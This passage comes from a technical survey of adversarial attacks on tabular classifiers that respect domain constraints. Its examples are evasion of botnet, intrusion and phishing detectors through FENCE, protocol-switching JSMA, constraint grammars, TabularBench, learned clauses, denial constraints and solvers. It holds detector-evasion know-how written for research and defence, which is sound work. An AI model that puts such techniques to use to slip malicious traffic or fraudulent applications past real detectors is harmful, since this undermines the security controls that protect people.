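- For summary statistics, it divides the new total by the new count to get the mean, then lowers the minimum or raises the maximum if the added value falls outside them.

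In one of Chernikova and Oprea's altered rows, the attacker adds 12 connections on port 443, the port for encrypted web traffic. The log entry they print for such a connection has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, or 112,404 bytes in total, under the cap of 87 × 1,500 = 130,500. In a hypothetical case, the machine had already made three connections on that port, of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 bytes, and all 12 new ones match the printed entry.

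| Port 443 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 15 |
| Total bytes sent | 9,000 | 1,357,848 |
| Fewest bytes in a connection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Most bytes in a connection | 5,000 | 112,404 |
| Mean bytes per connection (implied) | 3,000 | 90,523 |

An attack designed for images could have raised the total and left the maximum at 5,000, but 15 connections of at most 5,000 bytes cannot send 1.36 million bytes. FENCE updates the maximum along with the total. It only adds traffic, so the botnet's existing connections stay in place and the machine keeps doing what the attacker wanted.

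Chernikova and Oprea claim that FENCE guarantees feasible rows by design. The guarantee covers only the relations coded into the update functions, and it requires that feature families not overlap. If a lender's table contains both the instalment and the ratio of the loan to the borrower's income, the loan amount appears in two formulas. An update that treats them as separate families would repair one and break the other, so the designer has to merge them and choose an order for recomputing the columns. This is manageable for a few formulas but laborious when many share features.

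### Primary features

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, took a different route and learned many of the constraints from data. They define a primary feature as one whose value limits the values that other features can take. Secondary features impose no such limits. In network traffic the natural primary feature is the protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP), because services and packet flags depend on it. Each constraint is a conditional:

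if x has primary feature k, then x₁ ∈ Y₁ and x₂ ∈ Y₂ and … and xₙ ∈ Yₙ

Here Yᵢ is the set of values that feature i may take under k. For instance, if a connection uses TCP, its port must be a number from 1 to 65,535.

A person chooses the primary features, and the program then uses a heuristic that permits a feature under a protocol if at least one training row contains both. Sheatsley and colleagues applied this method to NSL-KDD, a standard dataset for detecting network attacks. Its 41 features become 123 input columns for their model after one-hot encoding.

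| Protocol | Basic | Content | Timing | Host | Total permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 81 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 112 |
| UDP | 12 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| ICMP | 14 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 29 |

TCP traffic gives an attacker about four times as many features to work with as UDP traffic, so switching protocol can help, and the attack is able to do it. It adapts JSMA, an image attack that changes a few influential features one after another, by adding a check after each choice. If the chosen feature is itself a protocol, the attack switches the row to that protocol. If only one protocol permits the feature, it switches the row to that one. If several permit it but the current one doesn't, it switches the row to whichever of them it rates most influential. After any switch, it sets every feature that the new protocol doesn't permit to 0 and limits later changes to permitted features.

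Sheatsley and colleagues describe a case in which a UDP connection uses the file-transfer service TFTP and the attack would change the service to FTP. In the training data, FTP occurs only with TCP, so the program also changes the protocol to TCP, clears the features that don't belong to TCP, and continues within the TCP set. If the attack changes the protocol first, the clearing step removes the UDP service, and the row has no service unless a later step picks one.

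This scheme gives a union of boxes, one for each protocol. Within a box, each feature varies independently over its own set, so no constraint there relates two numeric features. The scheme can express "FTP requires TCP", but not the packet-size limit, the instalment formula, or even the rule that a hostname is no longer than its URL.

The heuristic can permit invalid combinations and forbid valid ones. A single corrupted training row that pairs UDP with FTP would make the program permit that combination. A legitimate but rare pairing that never occurs in the training data stays forbidden, as Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge. Because the program checks only pairs of a protocol and one other feature, it also accepts a service and a flag that each occur with TCP but never with each other.

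Switching protocol may also mean that the altered row no longer describes an attack. An intrusion that exploits a weakness in a UDP service won't work over TCP, even if the row's features are consistent with each other. The authors distinguish limits on the domain from limits on the adversary, and in further experiments they add constraints meant to preserve the attack's behaviour.

### What a general language replaced

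Simonetto and colleagues objected in 2021 that the FENCE code was too closely tied to botnet data for reuse elsewhere, and that adaptations of existing attacks, including the one by Sheatsley and colleagues, covered only simple constraints. The first objection is fair to make about the code but a little harsh on the approach. Chernikova and Oprea applied FENCE to a second task, the domain classifier with 89 features in seven families, and describe the update functions as reusable. But for each new table, someone must still define the attack's objective, the families and their representatives, the code that updates each family, and the translation back to raw data.

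The general language replaced most of that with a list of formulas. The user writes formulas that every row must satisfy, and the attack algorithms take them as input. The language can express most of what both older schemes could. The limit on the ratio of bytes to packets becomes B ≤ 1,500 · P, and the rule that FTP requires TCP becomes "FTP = 0 or TCP = 1". Formulas can share features, so the user doesn't have to sort the columns into families.

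Unlike a FENCE update, in which the designer has decided which feature moves and which follow, a formula has no direction. The instalment equation, for example, determines any one of its four quantities from the other three. Attacks that work from formulas still need a direction to correct a row, and the repair step in the 2024 attack sets it by convention, recomputing whichever feature stands alone on one side of an equality.

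An attack driven by formulas also loses the last step of FENCE, the return to raw data. For the botnet task, FENCE ends with log entries for connections that the attacker could open. The formula-driven attack ends with a row, and someone still has to find a loan or a web page that produces it. FENCE could not always return to raw data either. For the domain classifier, Chernikova and Oprea had only the extracted features, not the underlying web traffic, so they could enforce constraints only on the row.

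## A grammar for writing constraints

The language that takes the place of hand-built update functions fits on two lines. Simonetto and colleagues designed it in 2021 after reviewing the constraints that earlier papers had dealt with. They present it as a grammar, a set of rules for building long formulas out of short ones:

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

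The sign := means "is one of the following", and vertical bars separate the options. For a given row, a formula ω is true or false, and a numeric expression ψ evaluates to a number. The sign ⪰ stands for any of the comparisons <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >, and ⊕ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Formulas can contain other formulas, so conditions can nest to any depth.

### When a row satisfies a formula

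To check a row, a program first works out the numeric expressions, then the comparisons between them, and finally the "and"s and "or"s.

| Construct | Value, or condition for the altered row to satisfy it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c | the constant itself | 36 |
| f | the feature's value in the altered row | the term, T |
| xᵢ | the value of feature i in the original row | the term before the attack |
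| ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | the result of the arithmetic | I · T, the total repaid |
| ψ₁ ⪰ ψ₂ | the comparison holds between the two numbers | I · T ≥ L |
| f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ} | f equals at least one number in the list | T ∈ {36, 60} |
| ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | the row satisfies both formulas | L > 0 ∧ R > 0 |
| ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | the row satisfies at least one formula | T = 36 ∨ L ≥ 5,000 |

Simonetto and colleagues rely on these ordinary meanings and do not define truth separately, but they require a formula's penalty to be zero or less exactly when the formula holds.

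The symbol xᵢ appears in every change constraint and in no state constraint. The list in a membership formula can also contain xᵢ. For example, f ∈ {xᵢ, 0} lets the attacker clear a field but not enter a new value, and f ∈ {xᵢ, xᵢ + 1} lets a count increase by at most one.

The constructs ∈ and ≠ are shorthand. T ∈ {36, 60} means T = 36 ∨ T = 60, and a ≠ b means a < b ∨ a > b. The longer form of ≠ is safer because the 2021 paper's table for turning formulas into penalties has no entry for ≠.

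### The loan rules as formulas

Let O be the number of open accounts and A the total number of accounts. Most of the rules from earlier sections then take one line each.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The term is 36 or 60 months | T ∈ {36, 60} |
| Open accounts cannot exceed total accounts | O ≤ A |
| The amount is between 1,000 and 35,000 | L ≥ 1,000 ∧ L ≤ 35,000 |
| Three housing columns form a one-hot block | f₁ ∈ {0, 1} ∧ f₂ ∈ {0, 1} ∧ f₃ ∈ {0, 1} ∧ f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 1 |
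| Feature i is immutable | f = xᵢ |
| A URL that contains "http" contains a slash | a ≤ 0 ∨ b > 0 |

The grammar has neither "if … then" nor "not", so the URL rule uses "or" and replaces the condition a > 0 with its opposite, a ≤ 0.

This always works, because each of the six comparisons has its opposite among the other five: < and ≥, > and ≤, = and ≠. If the condition has several parts, "not (p and q)" becomes "not p, or not q". Suppose a lender caps loans at 2,000 for applicants who rent and have no job. With yes/no columns for renting and employment, the formula is

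rents = 0 ∨ employed = 1 ∨ L ≤ 2,000

A rule that runs in both directions needs two cases. In an earlier example, −1 in the column for months since a missed payment meant that the borrower had never missed one, and the attacker could neither create nor remove that code. The formula is

(f = −1 ∧ xᵢ = −1) ∨ (f ≠ −1 ∧ xᵢ ≠ −1)

The 2021 paper assumes, for simplicity, that every feature runs from 0 to 1, but people think of constraints in units such as months and euros. Suppose open accounts (O) range from 0 to 40 in the data and total accounts (A) from 0 to 160. A borrower with 8 open accounts out of 20 then has scaled values of 0.2 and 0.125, so the rule O ≤ A rejects an ordinary row. On scaled values the rule must be 40 · O ≤ 160 · A. Whoever writes the formulas has to either include the scaling or apply them to unscaled rows.

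### The instalment formula has a power in it

The instalment formula contains (1+R)^T, but the grammar has no power operator. Repeated multiplication can replace a power only when the exponent is a known whole number, and T is a feature, so its value varies between examples.

The rule on terms provides a way out. Since T can only be 36 or 60, the formula can treat each case separately. Write P₃₆ for 36 copies of (1 + R) multiplied together, and P₆₀ for 60 copies. Dividing the top and bottom of the original formula by the power leaves only one power in each case:

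(T = 36 ∧ I = L · R / (1 − 1/P₃₆)) ∨ (T = 60 ∧ I = L · R / (1 − 1/P₆₀))

The impossible loan has a term of 60 months and an instalment of 332.14. The 36-month part is false because T is 60. In the other part, P₆₀ is about 1.8167 and the right-hand side is 222.44, so the equality is false too. Both sides of the "or" are false, so the row fails.

The genuine 36-month loan also fails if a program checks the equality exactly, because the formula gives 332.1431 and the lender charges 332.14. The grammar has no rounding function, so the equality has to be replaced by two inequalities that allow half a cent either way, I − ψ ≤ 0.005 and ψ − I ≤ 0.005, where ψ is the right-hand side.

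The result is correct but very long. The two powers need 96 copies of (1 + R), and the pair of inequalities doubles that. Repeated squaring would compute both powers in 8 multiplications instead of 94, but the grammar can't name an intermediate result and reuse it, so every formula must write out its products in full. A short script can generate the text, so the length is more a nuisance than an obstacle.

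A finite list of cases can cover the loan data because lenders offer only certain loan terms. This approach would not work if the term could take any value in a range, and it would fail for the same reason on tables with continuous compounding or exponential decay.

### Whole numbers, other rows and zero denominators

The grammar can express "f is a whole number" only if f has both an upper and a lower limit. When all other features are fixed, each comparison depends only on the sign of a polynomial in f, which has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. A formula can therefore switch between true and false only finitely many times as f grows, but "f is a whole number" switches infinitely many times if either limit is missing.

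A constraint can list a feature's allowed values when there are few of them, as in O ∈ {0, 1, …, 90} for open accounts. A loan amount in whole euros from 1,000 to 35,000 would need a list of 34,001 numbers.

The grammar also has no sign for a sum over many columns, or for a maximum. Both are easy to write out. A column M equals the larger of a and b when

M ≥ a ∧ M ≥ b ∧ (M = a ∨ M = b)

Written out in this way, the malware table's rule on imported functions names each column and probably has thousands of terms.

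The grammar cannot express rules that involve other rows, because a formula can refer only to one altered row and its original. It cannot require that no two applications share a reference number, or that a customer's total loans stay below a limit. Rules about sequences may also involve other rows, depending on the table's layout. In a bank statement, for example, each balance equals the previous balance plus the latest payment. Twelve short equalities can express this rule if the table puts twelve months in one row, but the grammar cannot express it if each month has its own row.

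Sometimes a consequence of such a rule can be expressed using a single row. In the botnet data, a row is possible only if some set of n connections has the listed smallest, largest and total byte counts. This condition refers to records outside the row. However, for two or more connections whose byte counts can take any value, it is equivalent to the exact bounds on the total from the previous section, which use only the row's own columns. Those bounds had to be derived by hand, and the algebra is harder for more complicated summaries, such as a median together with a variance.

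Division by zero has no defined result in the grammar. Simonetto and colleagues offer f₁/f₂ < f₃ as a typical relation between features, and when f₂ is 0 the formula is neither true nor false. This also undermines the trick of absorbing "not" into a comparison. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0/0 gives a special value called "not a number", and both f₁/f₂ < f₃ and its opposite f₁/f₂ ≥ f₃ then count as false. Multiplying out avoids the division but needs care with signs:

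(f₂ > 0 ∧ f₁ < f₃ · f₂) ∨ (f₂ < 0 ∧ f₁ > f₃ · f₂)

As written, this constraint rejects every row in which f₂ is 0. Accepting some of them requires a third case. The loan formula has the same gap for an interest-free loan, where R = 0 makes the expression 0/0 although the correct instalment is L/T. Adding the case R = 0 ∧ I · T = L fixes this, up to rounding.

### Adding constraints as a defence

Simonetto and colleagues also invented constraints to make attacks harder, and wrote them outside their own grammar. They took pairs of important features that the attacker can change and gave each pair a new yes/no column, fₑ. It is 1 when exactly one of the two features is at or above its average in the training data. The new constraint requires fₑ to match this definition:

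fₑ = (m₁ ≤ f₁) ⊕ (m₂ ≤ f₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages, and ⊕ now means "exactly one of the two", although the grammar uses the same sign for arithmetic. The formula treats the truth of a comparison as a number, which the grammar doesn't allow. A version that obeys the grammar has to list the cases:

(fₑ = 1 ∧ ((f₁ ≥ m₁ ∧ f₂ < m₂) ∨ (f₁ < m₁ ∧ f₂ ≥ m₂))) ∨ (fₑ = 0 ∧ ((f₁ ≥ m₁ ∧ f₂ ≥ m₂) ∨ (f₁ < m₁ ∧ f₂ < m₂)))

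After retraining with the extra columns, the success rate of the paper's search attack fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan neural network and from 100% to zero on the botnet network.

A real applicant may not face the same difficulty. Changing a yes/no column moves a row by 1, and the distance limit for loans was 0.2. If the new columns count towards the distance, the attacker cannot move one feature of a pair past its average unless the other crosses at the same time. But a lender would compute fₑ itself from the submitted values, so a change in fₑ would not count against the applicant's limit. At least part of the measured protection may come from including a column in the distance that only the lender fills in.

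### The classes in TabularBench

TabularBench implements the grammar in Python. The rule on accounts becomes `Feature("open_acc") <= Feature("total_acc")`, and features can also be identified by column number, as in `Feature(0) == Feature(1) + Feature(2)`. The library redefines Python's operators for these objects, so each expression builds a formula instead of computing a result. The same formula can later be used to check rows or compute gradients.

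| Grammar | TabularBench |
|---|---|
| c | `Constant(36)` |
| f | `Feature("term")` |
| +, −, ×, ÷ | the ordinary Python signs, plus `SafeDivision` and `Log` |
| <, ≤ | `LessConstraint`, `LessEqualConstraint`, or the signs |
| = | `==` for an exact match, `EqualConstraint` to allow a tolerance |
| ∨ | `OrConstraint`, or the sign `\|` |
| ∧ | `AndConstraint`, for which Python's matching sign is `&` |
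| xᵢ | no class in the documented examples |

When constraints are written as Python expressions, each comparison needs its own brackets, because `|` takes precedence over `==`. The words `or` and `and` cause worse problems, because Python doesn't let a library redefine them. Joining two formulas with `or` would normally keep only the first, which makes the constraint set stricter than its author believes. A chained comparison such as `a <= b <= c` contains a hidden `and` and would normally keep only `b <= c`, which makes the set looser. Python raises no error in either case.

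The library goes beyond the published grammar in a few places. `SafeDivision` and `Log` take a fallback value for a zero input, and users can add operators by extending a class called `MathOperation`. The documentation's list of built-in arithmetic names the four basic operations and then trails off, so it doesn't settle whether a power is among them. The logarithm is enough for the loan formula anyway. Solving the formula for (1+R)^T gives I / (I − L · R), and taking logarithms of both sides gives

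T · log(1 + R) = log(I / (I − L · R))

For the loan of 10,000 at 1% over 36 months, both sides are about 0.3582. This version does not use exponentiation or separate cases, and it works for any term as long as the rate is above zero and the instalment exceeds the first month's interest.

The logarithmic version has a drawback that the grammar alone would not reveal. The repair step in the 2024 attack by Simonetto and colleagues needs a single feature on one side of an equality. The logarithmic version has no feature by itself on either side, so the attack could no longer repair the instalment. Two formulas that accept exactly the same rows can therefore differ in usefulness.

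Types, bounds and mutability don't appear among the formulas at all. TabularBench keeps them in a separate metadata table with one line per column of data. For the loan example it might look like this:

| Feature | type | min | max | mutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| loan_amnt | int | 1,000 | 35,000 | yes |
| term | int | 36 | 60 | yes |
| installment | real | 15 | 1,500 | yes |
| open_acc | int | 0 | 90 | no |
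| total_acc | int | 1 | 170 | no |

The type `int` replaces the list of 34,001 amounts. The other types are real numbers, categories and dates. Keeping the bounds in a table, separate from the formulas, is sensible because every column needs a line in the table and writing 756 pairs of bounds as formulas would be tedious.

A rule that a count may not decrease is hard to express in the metadata table, which has one minimum for the whole column, because the rule requires each row's minimum to be its original value. The grammar expresses this as f ≥ xᵢ. In the library, a user would need either a class that supplies the original row or to set the bounds row by row.

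Both account columns in this table are immutable, so an attack cannot violate the formula O ≤ A, which the original row satisfies. The formula would still help to catch errors in the data.

### Adding a 48-month loan

To add a 48-month term, the documentation's example replaces the formula at index 3 in the list of loan constraints, which takes two lines of Python. The edit's effect on the attack depends on the other constraints.

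Every row that was valid before is still valid, so an attacker who could search exhaustively would do at least as well as before. The distance limit determines whether the attacker can reach any new valid rows. If scaling maps 36 months to 0 and 60 months to 1, changing a 36-month loan to 48 months uses up TabularBench's entire standard limit of 0.5. The instalment formula then requires the amount, the rate or the instalment to change as well, which would exceed the limit, so the edit gives the attacker no new valid row. At the benchmark's larger limit of 5, the attacker can reach 48-month loans, and the training data presumably contains none.

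The form of the instalment formula also affects how easily a new loan term can be added. The version with separate cases for 36 and 60 months is false for every 48-month loan, because T matches neither case. Adding 48 months only to the rule on terms would therefore leave the set of valid rows unchanged. The versions with a true power or a logarithm need no edits to accept the new term. Allowing 72-month loans would also require raising the maximum in the metadata table.

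Editing constraints by index is fragile. The 2024 benchmark paper by Simonetto and colleagues gives two counts of the loan constraints that differ by one, so index 3 may not point to the same rule in every version. The documentation recommends extending the whole class to use a different set of constraints. Scores on the edited set also aren't comparable with published scores on the loan data.

### Use since 2021

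In 2024 Simonetto and colleagues reprinted the grammar without changes in their paper on the adaptive attack. They wrote that it can express all four families of constraint, and that these families cover every constraint in their datasets. For the loan data, this is true only with the split into cases or with a power operator that the grammar doesn't list. The language has grown in the software to include logarithms, fallback values, tolerances and custom operators, but the published definition hasn't changed.

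Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, reuse the constraint language and its translation into penalties, citing the existing definitions. They attack TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two models pretrained on many synthetic tables that classify new rows using labelled examples given as input, without further training. They use the loan, phishing URL and intensive-care datasets, with the constraint counts from the benchmark paper. They leave out the botnet and malware datasets because these have more features than the models accept, about 500 at most.

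On the loan data, the constrained attack cut TabPFNv2's accuracy to 8.5% and TabICL's to 10.2%, while the most robust specialised model kept 52.6%. No one had to write new formulas for TabPFNv2 and TabICL, even though they are a new kind of model. This is the main practical benefit of keeping the constraints separate from the attack code.

These papers share several authors, most of them at the University of Luxembourg, so they are weak evidence that other groups find the language convenient. Some work from 2026 does not use it, including *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* and the tests that Silva and colleagues ran with A2PM.

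## Clauses, denial constraints and solver formulas

The arithmetic grammar suits a person who knows a domain's rules and can write them down. Boolean clauses and denial constraints have more rigid forms, which makes it practical for a program to collect the rules from a table. Solver formulas can express everything in the grammar and more, and a solver can search for a row that satisfies all of them at once. The loan of 10,000 at 1% a month illustrates each language. Its instalment is 332.14 over 36 months and 222.44 over 60 months, so a 60-month term with an instalment of 332.14 is impossible for this loan.

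### Learning clauses from a table

A formula in conjunctive normal form is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a list of simple conditions, called literals, at least one of which must hold. In 1984 Leslie Valiant published an algorithm that learns such formulas from examples. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) applied it to tables of network traffic and phishing pages.

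The algorithm begins with every clause that the features allow. For each training row, it deletes the clauses that the row fails, leaving only those that every training row satisfies. It needs no examples of impossible rows, which a table of real records shouldn't contain.

Valiant's literals are true or false. For features with several values, Sheatsley and colleagues use sets, so the literal T ∈ {36} holds when the loan term T is 36 months. They first sort numbers into bins with OPTICS, which groups nearby values without a preset number of groups. A literal can then require the instalment to lie in a particular bin.

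Suppose every loan in a small training table is for 10,000, at monthly rates from 0.5% to 1.5%. The instalments run from 304.22 to 361.52 over 36 months and from 193.33 to 253.93 over 60 months, so they fall into two bins, "high" and "low". With one value in each literal, a clause combines one term with one bin, so there are four possible clauses.

| Clause | 36 months, high instalment | 60 months, low instalment | Result |
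|---|---|---|---|
| T = 36 ∨ I is low | satisfies | satisfies | kept |
| T = 36 ∨ I is high | satisfies | fails | deleted |
| T = 60 ∨ I is low | fails | satisfies | deleted |
| T = 60 ∨ I is high | satisfies | satisfies | kept |

The two remaining clauses require a 60-month loan to have a low instalment and a 36-month loan to have a high one. The genuine 36-month loan at 332.14 satisfies both. The impossible 60-month loan at 332.14 violates the clause "T = 36 ∨ I is low".

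The clauses also accept a 60-month loan at 1% with an instalment of 250, because 250 and the correct 222.44 fall in the same bin. Ben-Tov and colleagues object that the clauses in Valiant's method miss any dependency inside a bin, and that an attacker's changes are often small enough to stay within one. Narrower bins would help, but if instalments run from 15 to 1,500, one-cent precision takes 148,500 bins.

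### The cost of long clauses

Every clause has one literal for each feature, so clauses get longer as features are added. With one value per literal, the number of possible clauses is the product of the number of values each feature can take. Ten features with five values each give about 9.8 million clauses, and the algorithm may have to compare each one with every training row.

A rule about two features is spread over many long clauses instead of getting one short clause. If the loan table had eight more features with five values each, the rule "T = 36 ∨ I is low" would appear as 390,625 clauses, one for each combination of values of the other eight. Together these clauses are equivalent to the short rule, because any row that breaks the rule also breaks a long clause whose other literals all name values the row doesn't have. This helps explain why Ben-Tov and colleagues got about 51,000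 clauses for a bank's marketing table with only 11 features.

Sheatsley and colleagues cut their network table, NSL-KDD, from 41 features to 11 to make learning feasible, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The smaller table had 150,000 rows and about 10,000 possible clauses, of which the algorithm kept 5,330 in three minutes. For a phishing table with 10 features, it kept 1,995 clauses in seven seconds. Binning took far longer than learning, so the whole process took just over three days on the network data and about a day on the phishing data.

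Comparing one row with one clause took about 0.11 microseconds on average. At that speed, processing TabularBench's loan table, which has 28 features and 915,000 training rows, would take about ten months even if each feature had only two values. With three values each, it would take about 85,000 times as long.

These figures are for literals with a single value, the cheapest setting. Sheatsley and colleagues use a number k to limit how many values a literal may contain, and k = 1 restricts what the clauses can express. Suppose the lender offers loans of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. The rule that a 10,000 loan over 60 months has a low instalment is then

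L ∈ {20,000, 30,000} ∨ T ∈ {36} ∨ I ∈ {low}

The rule needs k = 2 because its first literal has two values. With k = 1, the nearest candidate clauses have only 20,000 or only 30,000 in that literal. The algorithm deletes the clause with only 20,000 because it would also require a low instalment from a 30,000 loan over 60 months, which actually costs 667.33 a month at 1%. No clause that survives at k = 1 rejects the impossible loan.

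Allowing larger sets multiplies the number of candidate clauses. A feature with five values has 5 literals at k = 1 and 30 if a literal can use any set of values except the empty and full sets. Ten such features with 30 literals each would give about 590 trillion clauses. Larger sets also make the formula stricter, and at the largest useful size it accepts only combinations of values that occur in the training table. Sheatsley and colleagues give an example with two features of four values each, where 4 of the 16 combinations occur in the data. The learned formula accepts 7 combinations at k = 1, 5 at k = 2 and exactly the original 4 at k = 3. They chose k = 1 for their experiments because it gives the attacker the most freedom. It is also the only setting that Ben-Tov and colleagues consider practical to run.

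### Denial constraints

Denial constraints come from database research, where they help to find errors in stored records. A denial constraint lists conditions that may not all hold for a pair of rows. In a table of addresses, for example, two rows may not have the same postcode and different cities. For every pair of rows r and s,

¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₘ)

where each predicate p has the form rᵢ ⋄ sⱼ. It compares feature i of one row with feature j of the other, and ⋄ is one of the six comparisons =, ≠, <, >, ≤ and ≥. Categories allow only = and ≠.

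With a prime to mark the values of the second loan, one such rule for loans is

¬(L ≤ L′ ∧ R ≤ R′ ∧ T ≥ T′ ∧ I > I′)

Four conditions cannot all hold for a pair of loans: the first loan is no larger than the second, its interest rate is no higher, its term is no shorter, and its instalment is higher. Any three of them can hold together. The rule follows from the instalment formula, but a program can discover it by comparing loans, without knowing the formula.

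An attack needs a condition on the altered row alone, so Ben-Tov and colleagues put a training row in the place of the second loan. Its values become constants. With a genuine 60-month loan of 10,500 at 1%, which has an instalment of 233.57, the rule becomes

L > 10,500 ∨ R > 1% ∨ T < 60 ∨ I ≤ 233.57

This formula is an "or" of the four negated conditions, which the arithmetic grammar can also express. It accepts the 60-month loan of 10,000 with a monthly payment of 222.44 and rejects the one with a payment of 332.14. Using a different training row in its place can give a much weaker formula.

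| Training row used as the second loan | Limit on the instalment of 10,000 at 1% over 60 months | Impossible loan at 332.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 at 1%, 60 months, 233.57 | at most 233.57 | rejected |
| 10,000 at 1%, 36 months, 332.14 | at most 332.14 | accepted |
| 9,500 at 1%, 60 months, 211.32 | none | accepted |

Even with the best of these rows, an incorrect instalment of 230 would pass. A second rule with every comparison reversed would use the 9,500 loan to set a minimum of 211.32. More training loans close to 10,000 would narrow the gap between the two limits, so denial constraints can approach the instalment formula without containing any arithmetic.

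The original rule covers every pair of rows, so each training row gives a separate condition on the altered row. A set D of denial constraints and n training rows therefore give |D| · n formulas. Ben-Tov and colleagues usually keep 5,000 denial constraints. The bank table has about 39,000 training rows, so using every row would produce about 196 million formulas for each altered row.

To avoid this, they rank the constraints, partly by how short they are, and keep a limited number of training rows for each. They choose the rows whose formulas hold for the largest share of the data. They usually keep one row per constraint, or 5,000 formulas in all. But that share is the same for every row in the table above, because genuine loans comply with the rule whichever row is used, so the program could keep a row that lets the impossible loan through.

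### Comparing only the same feature

The definition allows predicates that compare different features, but CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, compares each feature only with the same feature in the other row. Its constraints can still link several features by including a predicate for each, as in the rule about loans, but they cannot compare the number of open accounts O with the total number A.

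With comparisons between different features, the rule on accounts could be

¬(A ≤ A′ ∧ O > A′)

If one borrower has no more total accounts than another, the first cannot have more open accounts than the second has in total. When compared with a training row that has 20 total accounts, a row with 20 total accounts and 25 open ones violates this constraint, while a row with 20 total and 8 open satisfies it.

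Constraints that use only same-feature comparisons on these two columns cannot reject rows with more open accounts than total accounts. Of two borrowers, the one with more accounts in total may have more open accounts than the other, fewer, or the same number. Every combination of the two comparisons occurs among genuine pairs, so forbidding any of them would reject genuine data. Constraints that involve other columns might still reject some of the impossible rows.

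Ben-Tov and colleagues give two reasons for allowing only same-feature predicates. The running time of FastADC, the program they use to find the constraints, grows exponentially with the number of possible predicates. The bank table has four categorical features and seven ordered ones, which give 50 same-feature predicates, and comparing the ordered features with each other would raise this to 302. They also argue that most comparisons between different features are meaningless. Comparing age with account balance is meaningless, but a table's most useful rules often compare features with the same unit, such as two counts of accounts. Someone could list the few pairs worth comparing, and each pair would add only 12 predicates.

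Four of the five rules that the same researchers wrote by hand for the phishing table need more than fixed values. One compares two columns, requiring a URL to have more characters than digits. Three involve a sum or a multiplication, such as the rule that the shares of empty links and of links to other sites add up to at most 1. Allowing comparisons between columns would not be enough for these three, because denial constraints of this form have no arithmetic. The fifth rule, which needs only fixed values, is that if all of a page's links are empty, none can lead to another site.

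The researchers report that their program picked up coarse dependencies, including the one between digits and URL length, presumably indirectly. It missed the finer dependencies between the shares of links.

The same notation can express a change constraint. If the second row is the original version of the attacked row, ¬(f < f′) means that feature f may not decrease.

### Formulas for a solver

A solver such as Z3 takes a formula with unknown values and searches for values that make it true. It can also prove that none exist. The formulas can contain arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or" and "not", as well as the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", which make them first-order formulas. CaFA combines its denial constraints, the feature types and the limits on the change into one formula and passes it to Z3.

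A user can also name intermediate results in a solver formula, and so can write the powers in the instalment formula by repeated squaring, which the arithmetic grammar doesn't allow.

Checking a complete row is easy. With an amount of 10,000, a rate of 1% and a term of 60 months, the formula is true for an instalment of 222.44 and false for 332.14. The solver is useful when some values are not yet fixed. In the queries below, instalments are in whole cents and may differ from the formula's result by up to half a cent.

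| Fixed values | Open values | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| L = 10,000, R = 1%, T = 60 | I | 222.44 |
| R = 1%, T = 60, I = 332.14 | L, any number | for example 14,931.37 |
| R = 1%, T = 60, I = 332.14 | L, whole numbers only | none |
| R = 1%, I = 332.14 | T (36 or 60) and L, a whole number other than 10,000 | none |

The last query tests the constraint set from the earlier example, which makes both the rate and the instalment immutable and so leaves the attacker no loan other than the original. A solver can find this mistake before anyone runs an attack.

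The amount of computation such queries need depends on the kind of formula. Polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a set of linear inequalities over real numbers can all hold at once, which is the feasibility problem of linear programming.

Adding "or" makes the problem NP-hard, so every known algorithm for it can take exponentially long on the worst inputs. This is because a column with f = 0 ∨ f = 1 acts as a true/false variable, and enough of these columns can encode any Boolean formula. Requiring whole numbers has the same effect without an explicit "or", because a whole number from 0 to 1 is either 0 or 1. Clauses like Valiant's are already Boolean formulas. Sheatsley and colleagues use DPLL for them, which tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

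Constraints that multiply features together, such as the instalment formula when the rate is a variable, give polynomial equations. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide any such formula over the real numbers, but the best-known general method can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that the problem is undecidable over unbounded whole numbers, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution.

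| Kind of formula | Example | Cost of finding a valid row, or showing there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, real numbers, "and" only | O ≤ A, with fractions allowed | polynomial |
| Linear, with "or" | T = 36 ∨ T = 60 | NP-hard |
| Linear, whole numbers | whole-euro amounts | NP-hard |
| Polynomial, real numbers | instalment formula with an open rate | decidable but expensive |
| Polynomial, unbounded whole numbers | n·m ≤ S, with no maximum for any of the three | undecidable in general |

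Constraints on tables are easier to solve than these worst cases suggest. Whole-number features usually have a minimum and a maximum, so a program could in principle try every value. An attack also fixes most of a row before it calls the solver. Once the rate and term are fixed, the instalment formula is linear in the amount. Splitting the formula into 36-month and 60-month cases removes the variable T from the exponent. With T there, the formula wouldn't be a polynomial, and it isn't known whether any algorithm can decide all real-number formulas with exponentials.

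### Constraints for synthetic tables

Programs that generate artificial table rows need constraints for the same reason that attacks do. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, let users write linear inequalities of the form

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_d f_d + b ≥ 0

where the w's and b are constants, and > can replace ≥. The tables in their experiments have up to 31 constraints, with up to 17 features in one constraint. This language accepts 8 open accounts out of 20 and rejects 25 out of 20. But the valid rows always form a convex region, so constraints that accept loans of 36 and 60 months with otherwise identical values must also accept one of 48 months.

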